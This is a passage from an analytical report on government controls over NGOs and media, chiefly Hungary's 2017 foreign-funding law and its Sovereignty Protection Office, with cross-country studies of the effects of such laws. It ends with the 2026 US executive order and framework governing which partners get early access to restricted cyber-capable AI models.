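Since 2017, Hungary has introduced and then abolished two major controls on foreign-funded groups, the first after a court ruling and the second after an election. Because Hungary belongs to the European Union, its government risks fines and the loss of EU money if it disobeys the EU's highest court, whereas Russia has ignored the European Court of Human Rights with few consequences. Hungary is therefore a likely place for an outside court to undo such controls, if one can do so anywhere.

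### The 2017 law on foreign-funded groups

Parliament passed the first law on 13 June 2017, seven years after Viktor Orbán and his party, Fidesz, took office. Under the Hungarian National Assembly's *Act LXXVI of 2017* (2017), an association or foundation had to register once it received 7.2 million forints (about €20,000) from abroad in a year. The group had 15 days to notify a regional court, which entered it on the register as an "organisation receiving support from abroad". It had to put that description on its website and publications. It also had to report the name, country and city of any individual abroad who gave it at least 500,000 forints (about €1,500) in a year.

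If a group did not register, a prosecutor had to warn it twice and then ask the court for a fine of up to 900,000 forints (about €2,700). A court could eventually dissolve the group. Religious, sports and national minority organizations were exempt.

The law was milder than Russia's in some respects. It had an exact threshold, a court kept the register, and the label did not call anyone an agent. Parliament explained in the preamble that foreign interest groups might use foreign donations to promote their own interests in Hungarian politics, but the law took no account of what a group did. According to Átlátszó's *The War on NGOs*, those that registered included the Hungarian branch of the conservation group WWF and a dog shelter, which seems unlikely to be used in that way.

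According to Amnesty International's *Hungary* (2021), about 80 groups had registered by the end of 2017, while ten others publicly refused. The register had grown to 177 groups by March 2021. The authorities hardly enforced the law, but people from civic groups told Amnesty it had still harmed them. Schools and kindergartens had stopped working with foreign-funded groups for fear of political consequences, and companies and private donors increasingly gave anonymously. None of these groups reported losing an international institutional donor because of the law.

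Amnesty based these findings on 15 interviews, mostly with critics of the government. It was also one of 23 groups that had challenged the law in Hungary's Constitutional Court. At the time, the government was also campaigning against groups it linked to the philanthropist George Soros, so the interviews can't show how much of the harm came from the law.

Some of the damage to oversight work did not depend on the register. In 2017 the authorities ended four agreements with the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, which then lost the access to prisons and asylum detention centres that it had used to monitor conditions there. A ruling against the register would not restore that access.

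### Why the EU's court found the law unjustified

The European Commission took Hungary to the EU's Court of Justice in February 2018. The EU treaties protect movements of capital, including donations from abroad, so the case concerned economic law as well as freedom of association and privacy. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2020), issued on 18 June, went against Hungary on all these points.

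The judges first asked whether the law restricted donations. Hungary argued that the law's wording was neutral and that the Commission had no evidence of any practical effect. The judges looked instead at the rules' likely effects, and held that a compulsory label, read together with the preamble, would stigmatise groups and deter foreign donors.

Hungary then had to justify the restriction. The judges accepted that openness about funding is a legitimate aim, because some civic groups have a lot of influence on public debate. However, the law covered every group above the threshold, whether or not it had such influence, and presumed that all foreign money was suspect. Hungary also cited public security, for which it had to show a "genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat". It showed that foreign funding of civic groups had risen from about €228 million in 2010 to €565 million in 2015,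 but not that the increase had endangered public security.

The ruling left room for a narrower law. A state may treat money from outside the EU more strictly than money from inside it, and the judges suggested that rules aimed at groups with real influence on public life would be easier to defend.

### Four years from law to repeal

Hungary did not repeal the law at once. In the Hungarian government's *We are committed to transparency of non-governmental organisations* (2020), the justice minister, Judit Varga, said that society could legitimately expect NGOs to be open about their funding and that the government would ensure this "with due regard to the Court's judgment". In August 2020, about two months after the EU's court had ruled against the 2017 law, a public foundation that distributes EU grants in Hungary rejected an NGO's application because the NGO had not complied with the law.

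In February 2021 the Commission began a procedure that could have led to fines. In May parliament voted to repeal the law from 1 July. The law had lasted about four years, three before the ruling and just over one after it. By comparison, CNN got its White House passes back in six days.

Parliament replaced the register with audits. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *LexNGO2021* (2022) explains that the State Audit Office could now inspect most associations and foundations with a balance sheet of at least 20 million forints (about €52,000), and that nobody could challenge its published conclusions in court. The new law applied to groups "capable of influencing public life", a phrase that resembles the judges' description of groups that a state might reasonably target. But Amnesty International (2021) pointed out that the law gave no criteria for deciding which activities had such influence.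 The law met one of the court's main objections by no longer singling out foreign money, but it gave officials more discretion than the old threshold had.

The audit office began checking dozens of NGOs in May 2022, soon after a general election. Századvég, a think tank close to Fidesz, defended the checks by arguing that the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union had practically joined the opposition's campaign. Auditing a large charity can be reasonable, but auditing a group because of its political statements penalizes speech. Századvég's argument makes the critics' suspicion more plausible.

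### The Sovereignty Protection Office

In December 2023 parliament created the Sovereignty Protection Office, which began work on 1 February 2024. Its task was to identify people and organizations whose activities served foreign interests and might influence voters or democratic processes, especially if they had foreign support. It could demand any information, including personal data. It could also pass what it found to other authorities and publish reports on those it investigated. No court could review its investigations. The office could not fine anyone, so it relied mainly on publicity.

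In June 2024 the Sovereignty Protection Office began investigating Transparency International Hungary, an anti-corruption group, and Átlátszó, an investigative news site. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office Abolished* (2026) describes the office's targets as independent journalists, civic groups and academics with foreign funding. The harm is harder to measure than in India, where a cancelled registration shows up in a group's accounts. A source who wants to report a rigged contract may stay silent if the office can demand information about the journalist's contacts.

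The Commission took Hungary to court over the office in October 2024. Sixteen months later Juliane Kokott, an advocate general who advises the judges, concluded that the law broke EU rules on services, capital, data protection and fundamental rights. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-829/24* (2026) attributes a chilling effect both to journalists' fear of an accusatory report or criminal proceedings, which might lead them to censor themselves, and to their duty to help the office identify anonymous sources. These are predictions, as in the earlier case, and Kokott did not measure how much journalists had censored themselves.

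She accepted that a state may act against foreign disinformation and covert attempts to influence its democracy, but objected to powers that went further than this required. The Commission did not challenge Hungary's right to ban foreign financing of political parties and candidates. The court apparently had not ruled by the time parliament abolished the office.

### The 2025 bill

A Fidesz member of parliament introduced a much harsher bill in May 2025. It would have let the government, on the office's recommendation, list organizations that it thought threatened Hungary's sovereignty by using foreign money to influence public life. Listed groups would have needed permission to accept foreign support and would have lost the share of income tax that Hungarians can assign to a charity. The bill would have combined Russian-style designation with Indian-style control over donations.

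Nonprofit.hu's *Analysis of the impact of the draft law on transparency* reports a survey in which 55.7 percent of civic groups expected the law to affect them and 28.3 percent did not. None of the groups that expected to be affected thought they were trying to influence elections, but many campaigned on public issues, which might have been enough for the law to affect them. Groups that felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, so the true share of groups expecting to be affected could be lower.

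After large protests, Fidesz postponed the vote in June 2025, and parliament apparently never passed the bill. Fidesz still had its majority, so the delay is more likely due to protest and disagreement within the governing camp than to a court ruling or an election result. The approaching election may have made the protest and disagreement harder to ignore.

### The 2026 election and the abolition

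Péter Magyar's Tisza party had promised to abolish the office if it won the election of April 2026, which it did. On 15 June parliament removed the office from the constitution, and on 30 June, about seven weeks after the new government took power, it voted to abolish the office by 135 to 44, with 6 abstentions. Fidesz and its ally voted against, and the far-right party Mi Hazánk abstained, according to Xinhua's *Hungarian parliament votes to abolish Sovereignty Protection Office* (2026).

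The constitutional amendment and part of the abolition law needed a two-thirds majority. If Tisza had won a smaller majority, the office would probably have survived the election, under leaders the previous government had chosen.

Német (2026) sets out both sides' arguments. According to the bill, the office performed no real public function and existed to put political pressure on citizens, organizations and the press. The office's president, Tamás Lánczi, said Brussels had ordered its abolition. Fidesz said Tisza was dismantling one of Hungary's most important means of self-defence at a time of grave threats from east and west.

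Fidesz is right that foreign governments try to influence elections secretly, and Kokott accepted that a state may respond. The office's supporters could add that an office that only publishes reports is less coercive than a prosecutor. The justice ministry took over the office's assets but not its duties, so it is unclear who will now expose foreign influence that is covert but legal. The office's methods are harder to defend. It chose its own targets, accused them in public and answered to no court, so a group it accused wrongly could not make it check the facts.

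### What remains

The abolition law did not address media ownership. In 2018 a single foundation, KESMA, took control of 476 pro-government outlets, including every regional daily newspaper. The government declared the merger to be of national strategic importance, which kept the competition authority from investigating it, according to a submission by Ökotárs and others (2021) to the UN's review of Hungary's human rights record. Orbán's government also spent most of its advertising budget on friendly outlets. A newspaper can lose that income without breaking any rule or appearing on any list, and it has no right to government advertising.

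Ordinary licensing was useful to the old government too. In 2019 the media authority declined to renew the frequency of Civil Rádió, Hungary's oldest community radio station. Ökotárs and others say its offences were minor, such as playing the wrong proportion of Hungarian music.

It is not yet clear how far the new government will change media ownership or the use of state advertising, or whether the audits of NGOs will continue. There is also no clear sign that it has created press or NGO controls of its own. It has made rapid changes at other state watchdogs, and Pester Lloyd's *Behördenumbau und Ermittlungen gegen ehemalige Regierungsspitzen* (2026) reports that Magyar dismissed the head of one in June. There may have been good reasons for this, but a government with a two-thirds majority in parliament could create a new sovereignty office as quickly as it abolished the old one.

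### Court, money, voters or refusal

The court deserves most of the credit for ending the 2017 law. Orbán's government had ignored criticism from the UN and the Council of Europe, and changed course only after it lost the case. The threat of fines probably helped, since parliament voted for repeal three months after the Commission's formal notice. However, Varga said the government had sent the Commission its plan six days before that notice, so the ruling and earlier pressure may have been enough. A judgment on the register could not easily repair other harm to NGOs. The Helsinki Committee did not recover its access to prisons, and Ökotárs and others said small rural groups had become reluctant to speak up.

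Withholding EU money has a mixed record. In December 2023, the month parliament created the office, the Commission judged that Hungary's reforms were enough to release about €10.2 billion. The conditions for that money concerned the courts, so Hungary could qualify for it while adding a new control on NGOs. In February 2026 another advocate general advised the EU's court to annul the release because Hungary had not carried out the required reforms, Newsday reports. Fines don't always work either. Gazda (2026) notes that Hungary owes €1 million a day over its asylum rules, and the new government has also refused to carry out the EU's migration pact.

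EU money may have encouraged Magyar's government to act fast. In October 2026 the EU ended its proceedings against Hungary and released another €4.2 billion, according to Teraz.sk's *EÚ ukončila konanie voči Maďarsku, uvoľnila 4,2 miliardy eur* (2026). But the change of government was decisive, because Tisza had already promised to abolish the office, and Fidesz had kept it open while the same money was frozen.

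Voters therefore ended the office, though they may have cared more about prices or corruption than about NGOs. The timing was partly luck, because the office opened 26 months before an election. Had it opened just after one, its targets could have waited almost four years for the next. Elections are also a remedy only where the opposition can still win, which is no longer possible in Russia.

The groups' refusal to register achieved less. Ten groups avoided the label and, as far as Amnesty could tell, faced few penalties in court, but the register kept growing. One NGO director told Amnesty that the government preferred to let critical groups stay open, because closing them would have deprived it of a useful enemy and caused an international scandal. In Georgia, a much wider boycott led parliament to pass harsher laws.

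## How large are the effects? Statistical studies and experiments

Many countries have passed restrictive NGO laws that drew less attention than those in Russia, Georgia, India and Hungary. Right, Springman and Wibbels (2024), in *The Effect of NGO Laws on Bilateral Aid Flows*, count 60 aid-receiving countries that passed such laws between 2005 and 2019. Comparisons that include the lesser-known cases can show whether the damage in the famous ones is typical, but it is much harder to show that a law caused the damage.

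### When governments restrict foreign money

*Hands Off My Regime!* (Dupuy, Ron and Prakash, 2016) studied when governments in 153 low- and middle-income countries limited foreign funding for NGOs from 1993 to 2012. It used event history analysis, which estimates how a country's circumstances change its chance of adopting a law in a given year. An increase of one log unit in foreign aid, nearly a tripling if the logarithms were natural, raised the probability of a restrictive law by 6.7 percent. Where aid combined with competitive elections, the increase was 11 percent.

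These effects are probably small. About 39 of the countries adopted such a law over the two decades, or a little over 1 percent a year. If the 6.7 percent is a relative increase, nearly tripling a country's aid would raise its yearly chance of adopting one from about 1.3 percent to 1.4, which is too small a change to predict which country would be next. But the pattern fits Dupuy and colleagues' explanation that governments see foreign-funded groups as a political threat and often act after winning a contested election. The sample leaves out rich countries, so it provides little evidence about Israel or the United States.

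Other research also suggests that governments restrict civic groups in response to a threat. According to *When States Crack Down on Human Rights Defenders* (Bakke, Mitchell and Smidt, 2019), pressure from these groups gives some governments a reason to silence them. A government that has signed a human rights treaty and still tortures prisoners has a particular interest in stopping people from counting the victims. *The Assault on Civil Society* (Chaudhry, 2022) examines why states choose legal restrictions over violence. Laws attract less condemnation than violence, and many citizens will see them as ordinary regulation.

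### Separating the law from the threat

If threatened governments are more likely both to pass NGO laws and to jail critics, the laws will look harmful even if they have no effect. Suppose that 100 governments face a serious protest movement and 100 do not, and that 60 of the threatened governments and 10 of the calm ones pass an NGO law. Suppose also that within two years half of the threatened governments and a tenth of the calm ones jail their critics, whether or not they passed the law.

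| | With the law | Of these, jailed critics | Without the law | Of these, jailed critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened | 60 | 30 (50%) | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| Calm | 10 | 1 (10%) | 90 | 9 (10%) |
| All | 70 | 31 (44%) | 130 | 29 (22%) |

A researcher who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that the law doubled the risk of repression. If she compared threatened governments only with each other, she would find no difference. But that comparison requires measuring the threat, and no dataset includes a president's private fear of losing the next election.

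Most cross-country studies control for things like protests, wealth and the level of democracy, which removes only measured differences between countries. Measuring the law a year before the repression doesn't help much either, because a threat to the government may have come before both. A stronger method compares each country with itself before and after the law. This removes lasting differences, such as a long authoritarian tradition, but not the effect of a threat that arose just before the law passed, as the mass protests did in Russia in 2012. Researchers can also build a "synthetic" comparison from countries that had similar earlier records but no such law. This handles slow trends better, but it can't separate the effect of a law from that of the sudden crisis that provoked it.

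Random assignment would solve the problem. Researchers can't assign NGO laws to countries at random, but they can randomly vary what survey respondents read about an NGO. They can also compare groups on either side of a legal threshold. Hungarian groups just above and just below the 7.2 million forint limit in the 2017 law had the same government and the same hostile press, so a later difference between them would probably be due to the law. Some groups might have turned down donations to stay below the limit, which would complicate the comparison but would also be an effect worth counting.

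### What happens to foreign aid

*Do donors reduce bilateral aid to countries with restrictive NGO laws?* (Dupuy and Prakash, 2018) covers 134 aid-receiving countries from 1993 to 2012. After a country restricted foreign funding for NGOs, its aid from other governments was 32 percent lower, all else equal. Because the fall remained after controlling for democracy and civil liberties, Dupuy and Prakash attribute it to the practical problem that donors had lost the NGOs through which they delivered aid. However, a quarrel between a government and its donors could cause both the law and the cut in aid, and a democracy index might not reflect that quarrel.

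Right and colleagues looked at each donor separately, using records of more than two million projects that 19 donor governments funded in 110 countries from 2005 to 2019. They found no significant change in total aid across all donors, which conflicts with the 32 percent estimate. But donors that had spent an unusually large share of their aid on elections, human rights, independent media and similar work cut that spending by about 70 percent. Each of these donors had been spending an average of $4.7 million a year per country on this work, so the cut was about $3.3 million. A separate estimate, based on synthetic comparisons, was a fall of 57 percent in the first year and 84 percent by the fifth.

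The cuts remained about as large when Right and colleagues controlled for other signs of democratic decline, including the harassment of journalists and the fairness of elections. This makes the result more convincing than a before-and-after comparison, though donors may still have reacted to something these measures missed. The same donors mostly kept funding roads, schools and clinics, so a government that wants clinics but not election monitors has little to lose from passing such a law.

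In Cambodia, the five donors most committed to this work all cut it by at least half after a 2015 law. Sweden kept funding 12 local human rights groups through Diakonia, a Swedish NGO, but Diakonia kept a low profile to protect its staff and registration, and encouraged its local partners to do the same.

Chaudhry and Heiss, in *Are Donors Really Responding?*, used data on 148 countries from 1981 to 2013 and a design meant to estimate causal effects. They found that limits on advocacy reduced aid and changed where donors sent it. The three studies differ on how much total aid fell, but together they suggest that groups doing politically sensitive work lose the most.

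Private donors may not make up the difference. Chaudhry, Dotson and Heiss (2025), in *Navigating Hostility*, asked Americans to choose among hypothetical NGOs whose characteristics varied at random. People were less willing to give to an NGO that faced restrictions from its host government, unless it was open about its finances. Because the characteristics were random, a hidden political threat can't explain this result, but respondents weren't giving real money. Financial openness can also put a group's other donors at risk.

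The averages do not fit every country. The Hungarian groups Amnesty interviewed apparently lost no foreign institutional donors as a result of the country's 2017 law. In India, the home ministry can cut off foreign money directly, so donors' reactions matter less.

### Who survived in Ethiopia

Ethiopia's 2009 law barred groups with more than 10 percent foreign funding from human rights work and capped administrative costs at 30 percent. It did not define those costs, so officials could count free legal advice as administration. Dupuy, Ron and Prakash (2015), in *Who Survived?*, found that most local human rights groups disappeared, as did most "briefcase" NGOs, which existed mainly on paper to collect grants. The survivors rebranded or moved into permitted work.

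The number of local NGOs fell by about a quarter within two years, while the number working on human rights fell by about 90 percent. Only 12 or 13 of some 125 human rights groups managed to re-register. This contrast helps rule out a recession or a general fall in aid as the cause, since either would have hurt clinics and farming projects too. It doesn't show what would have happened without the law, because the government might have closed the same groups by other means. A few of the missing groups may also have kept their staff and office and called themselves child-welfare charities, though that is not much better than closure for a prisoner who wants someone to document a beating.

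Supporters of the law could fairly count the disappearance of the briefcase NGOs, which had no projects, as a benefit. But audits could have caught these groups without keeping foreign-funded groups out of human rights work.

Most of the damage in Ethiopia would not have shown up in aid figures alone. Officials let foreign governments negotiate exemptions for their own programmes, but local groups had no foreign ministry to negotiate for them. Because of the exemptions, international NGOs carried on much as before, and only two of the five donors most committed to democracy work reduced it.

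### Whether NGO laws predict wider repression

Chaudhry and Heiss (2021), in *NGO Repression as a Predictor of Worsening Human Rights Abuses*, tested whether restrictive NGO laws predict worsening abuses, using data on nearly every country from 1990 to 2013. They counted ten kinds of legal barrier, such as burdensome registration or required approval for foreign grants, and separately used ratings of how harshly each government treated civic groups in practice.

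Each additional legal barrier was associated with a fall of 0.013 in a country's human rights score the following year, on a scale from about −3 to 5. Harsher treatment in practice was a better predictor, with a one-point worsening, on a scale from about −3 to 3, associated with a fall of 0.05.

They then fitted their models to the years up to 2010 and predicted each country's place on a five-level scale of political terror for 2011 to 2013. A model with no information about NGOs got 376 of 485 cases right. Adding the total number of legal barriers raised this to 378, and adding the treatment ratings instead lowered it to 374. For the human rights scores, adding the treatment ratings reduced the typical error by about 0.25%, while adding the laws made the forecasts slightly worse.

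These are close to null results. Once a forecaster knows how repressive a country was last year, knowing its NGO laws barely improves a forecast of repression this year. Chaudhry and Heiss say that none of their estimates are causal, so the results don't show whether the laws contribute to repression. The stronger link with treatment may also partly reflect overlap between the measures, because the ratings cover arrests of activists, which also count as human rights abuses.

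A one-year forecast also misses the effects of laws that officials may not fully enforce until years later. Egypt passed a strict NGO law in 2002, but officials enforced it selectively, and the number of NGOs nearly doubled between 1993 and 2011. In December 2011, after the fall of President Hosni Mubarak and a year of violent protests, security forces raided 17 local and international NGOs, saying they had not registered. India also enforced its 1976 funding law unevenly for long periods. A sponsor of Russia's law on "undesirable" organizations called it a "weapon hanging on the wall that never fires", but officials now regularly add organizations to the list.

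The number of registered NGOs can rise while oversight declines. As the number of Egyptian NGOs grew, one of the most important critical groups, the Egyptian Organization for Human Rights, published less. It issued 17 press statements in 1999, nine of them on grave abuses. By then the authorities had frozen its assets and detained its secretary general, and a law passed that year required permission for foreign funding. In 2000 it issued six statements, none of them about abuses such as torture.

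Critics sometimes keep speaking out under pressure, at least at first. Across 159 countries from 1998 to 2007, Amnesty International issued more urgent appeals about governments that used more kinds of restriction on civic groups, up to about six, and fewer beyond that. Local groups can probably work around a few restrictions and ask for help abroad. When they also lose their funding, their ability to travel and their access to prisons, they have less evidence to send.

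Dupuy and Prakash (2020), in *Why Restrictive NGO Foreign Funding Laws Reduce Voter Turnout*, link limits on foreign funding to lower turnout in Africa, where 13 of 54 states had enacted such limits since 1990. They suggest that NGOs with less money do less to bring citizens together, and that people who see such a law may expect a rigged election. The second explanation again leaves the cause uncertain, because rigging may keep people at home whether or not there is a law.

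### Experiments on foreign funding and labels

The closest thing to an experiment on Russia's label comes from Israel. In *Foreign Agents?*, Efrat and Yair (2024) surveyed 2,613 people in January 2023 and gave each a short text about NGOs. They randomly varied whether the text described liberal or conservative groups, and whether it said that many NGOs got most of their money from Israelis or from abroad.

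On a hostility scale from 0 to 1, people rated foreign-funded groups at 0.54 and locally funded ones at 0.48. Support for restricting NGOs was 0.61 in both cases. Ideology mattered much more. Right-wing respondents rated conservative groups at 0.47 and liberal ones at 0.65, and left-wing respondents showed nearly as large a gap in the other direction. A government that wants support for a crackdown may therefore gain more from presenting NGOs as political opponents than from pointing to their foreign donors.

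In the experiment, respondents read a short text once. Israeli politicians had been denouncing foreign-funded groups for years, so respondents may have learned little from the text. It also carried none of the legal risks of a listing in Russia. *Stigmatization by an Authoritarian Government*, which draws on interviews and archives, describes a much longer process in Russia that a survey could hardly reproduce. The state revived a historical label, enforced it while NGOs contested it, and then spread the stigma further.

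People may also fail to notice a label. *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* reports a US experiment in which tags identifying state media on Twitter posts did not change belief in false claims, apparently because few people saw them. Fact-check labels did reduce belief. Russia's oversized notice was much more visible than the Twitter tags.

Polls by the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, suggest that many Russians paid little attention to the register at first. In 2021, 65 percent did not know of the register of "foreign agent" media, and about as many were indifferent to the listings, according to Meduza's *Polling shows that Russians just don’t care about ‘foreign agent’ designations* (2021). The Levada Center also found that, among people who knew of the law, the share who thought it was meant to put pressure on independent organizations rose from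 26 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2021.

The war seems to have reversed this. In Levada Center's *Mass perception of “foreign agents”* (2023), 63 percent knew of the law, and more people than two years earlier believed it was meant to limit harmful Western influence. A third said that a listing would worsen their attitude to the person or outlet. TASS's *More than 40% of Russians view foreign agents as enemies, traitors* reports a similar change in a poll by the state pollster, in which 65 percent of those who knew of the law called the label necessary, up from 54 percent in 2022. The label's effect on public opinion therefore probably depends on the political climate as well as its wording. These polls measure what people say about listed outlets, which may differ from what they read.

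### Income, audience and output after a listing

Days after the justice ministry listed Meduza in April 2021, its editors said it had lost almost all its earnings, The Moscow Times (2021) reported. The Bell's *New Russian law robs critical independent media of income* later put the loss at about 70 percent of advertising revenue that year, and said that successful crowdfunding had kept the site going. Both accounts come from Meduza, which was asking readers for money at the time of the first one. Still, the speed of the loss suggests that the listing caused it, since little else would make so many advertisers leave within days. They may have feared trouble with officials rather than distrusted Meduza, and experiments on readers' attitudes would not detect that fear.

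Effects on audience are much harder to isolate, because many outlets went through a listing, wartime censorship, website blocking and exile within a short period. The US think tank CEPA counts more than 100 independent Russian media projects in exile. Their combined website traffic has fallen to between a quarter and a third of its pre-2022 level, while their traffic on Telegram and YouTube has grown four- to sixfold. The gains do not simply offset the losses, because scrolling past a short post is not equivalent to reading a long investigation.

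JX Fund (2025), which supports journalists in exile, estimates that exiled Russian outlets reach about 9 percent of Russian adults. It also reports that over a year their reach more than doubled on Instagram and grew by 11 percent on YouTube. Re: Russia (2025) checked the trend with a broader sample that included individual bloggers and found no growth in YouTube subscribers and a modest rise in views. Independent Russian journalists have kept a substantial audience by working from exile, but the figures don't show how large it would have been without the restrictions.

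Outlets that are not labelled foreign agents may change their coverage more than those that are. Diplomatic Courier's *Russia’s Media Swaps Political Opposition for Entertainment* describes a count of headlines before and after Russia extended its foreign-agent law to foreign media in 2017. The unlabelled outlets published less about the opposition and more about culture and foreign media, and they ran more friendly items, such as a report on Putin's new puppies. The labelled outlets increased their controversial reporting. This is consistent with a chilling effect, but the count covered only five outlets, and their editors may have had other reasons for the change.

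NGOs have adapted too. Natalia Taubina of the Russian rights group Public Verdict says some re-registered as commercial companies to avoid the foreign-agent law, while others turned to crowdfunding. Re-registering stopped working when Russia's 2022 act extended the law to any person or organization. The draft order on bank records now threatens crowdfunding because it would let the justice ministry identify donors.

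## Who now approves access to restricted AI models

Press cards and NGO registers have existed long enough for researchers to count some of their effects. The US government's role in choosing AI users began only in June 2026, and officials have kept most of the documents about it secret. The public record consists of an executive order, some court filings, and news reports that rely heavily on unnamed sources.

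### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

At first the companies themselves chose who could use their restricted models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a handful of partners access to a Mythos model through its Project Glasswing programme. OpenAI has a similar group, Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model. Both companies often admitted major business customers, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July.

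According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the companies restrict these models because attackers as well as defenders can use them to find security flaws. Anthropic therefore gave access mainly to organizations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 2 June that it would extend access to 150 more entities in 15 countries, presumably through Glasswing. These programmes were private, so a newspaper that Anthropic turned away could not have invoked the First Amendment against the company the way CNN did against the White House.

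In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Those agreements concerned testing and security. The order President Trump signed four weeks later also dealt with who else would get the models.

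### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June, after postponing a similar one in May. Semafor reports that the earlier version gave the government 90 days to review a model and the final one only 30. The rules on access are in section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Section 3(a) requires officials to develop a classified method for measuring a model's cyber abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and then decides whether a model is covered. Those officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Because the method is classified, outsiders can't check why a particular model is or isn't covered.

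Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework in which developers can ask the government whether a model they are building is covered. They can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". Under section 3(b)(iii), they can also "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners", who get early access.

The 30 days come before the partners receive the model, and the order does not limit how long the partners can have it before everyone else does. The stated purposes of early access are "secure innovation" and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order does not specify how an organization applies, what it must prove, or whether it will get reasons for a refusal. Another section directs officials to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get cybersecurity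 tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order does not mention news organizations or NGOs, though "secure innovation" is broad enough to include a research group.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) repeats this assurance. Because the clause covers distribution as well as release, a compulsory government veto over early users would be hard to reconcile with it. A veto that companies accept voluntarily would not conflict with it. The clause also does not affect the government's powers under other laws.

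Under Section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A rejected applicant who went to court would therefore need to rely on the Constitution or a statute.

### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive under export-control law. Anthropic suspended Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 worldwide. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a brief in a lawsuit over government records, is the source for these details and cites another company's complaint and an essay in the law forum Lawfare. According to the brief, the bureau had never before used its export powers to control access to a model.

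Fable 5 was the version open to the public, so the suspension affected ordinary customers as well as Anthropic's chosen partners. A researcher halfway through a study of Fable 5 would have lost access that day, whatever the study was about.

Anthropic then restored access to Mythos 5 for a limited group, reportedly more than 100 US organizations, whose names remain undisclosed. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed at the government's request to limit its upcoming models to partners the government had vetted, though no public order required this. The bureau lifted all the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

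These events make the word "voluntary" harder to interpret. A company that has just seen a competitor lose its main products at 90 minutes' notice has a strong reason to agree if officials ask it to limit a release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how the suspension affects industry compliance. OpenAI may also have shared the government's worries about its model, since it was already restricting its cybersecurity tools.

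Although the export controls on Mythos 5 have ended, Anthropic still decides who may use the version with fewer safeguards. An NGO that misses early access to a covered model can use it once the developer releases it, but one that needs the safeguards removed may never get access.

### Gold Eagle

On 14 July the White House announced Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June order had called for. Section 2(d) of the order gives the Treasury the lead, in consultation with the NSA and other agencies. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws, checks that they are real, and helps organize repairs and distribute patches. It deals with the flaws that the models find, so an organization might receive a warning from Gold Eagle without using the model that found the flaw.

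The government did not name the companies taking part or publish their terms. The companies rely on legal protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which were due to expire on 30 September unless Congress extended them. A senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without an extension. The Congressional Research Service also noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

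The same act helps keep shared information out of freedom-of-information releases, so a reporter who wanted to know how long an agency had left a reported security flaw unpatched might get nothing from the clearinghouse's files.

### CNBC's report and the White House's denial

Three days after the Gold Eagle announcement, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was now dictating which companies and other organizations could use the newest models. A White House official replied that the government does not approve private companies' AI releases.

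Both statements could be true, because a government can leave the release to the company and still control who gets the model beforehand. Later evidence supports CNBC's sources on early access. In October the government described 28 of its records as messages telling AI companies which trusted partners it had cleared. This description doesn't show whether a company could have ignored a refusal.

### A rulebook that only the companies have seen

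Officials finished the framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. On 4 August, White House staff went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and some other companies, but the administration decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that companies that were not invited did not know what the framework contained, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

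*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes parts of a framework for closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. A source told Nolan that the framework did not clearly define either condition. Companies are to submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and officials from several parts of the administration review them. During the review, the models stay in a high-security environment that logs all access, and even the developer's staff have limited use of them.

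The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Several Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, release such models, and Nolan describes them as close to the American frontier. A newspaper could use one, without asking Washington or a company for permission, to test whether freely available AI can break into a water utility's network. This would not let it check OpenAI's or Anthropic's claims about their own restricted models.

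Groups that seldom agree objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which wants stronger AI rules, said a rulebook doesn't work if only the tech companies know what is in it. On 9 September, ARI joined 27 other organizations, including Americans for Prosperity and the Center for American Progress, in asking Trump to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that national security or confidentiality may justify withholding some parts, but asks for the standards, requirements and structure to be published. It warns that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller developers.

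Companies that wanted to become partners were also unsure how membership worked. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported confusion outside the administration, and described membership that September as perhaps one of the most sought-after in corporate America.

### The lawsuit over the partner list

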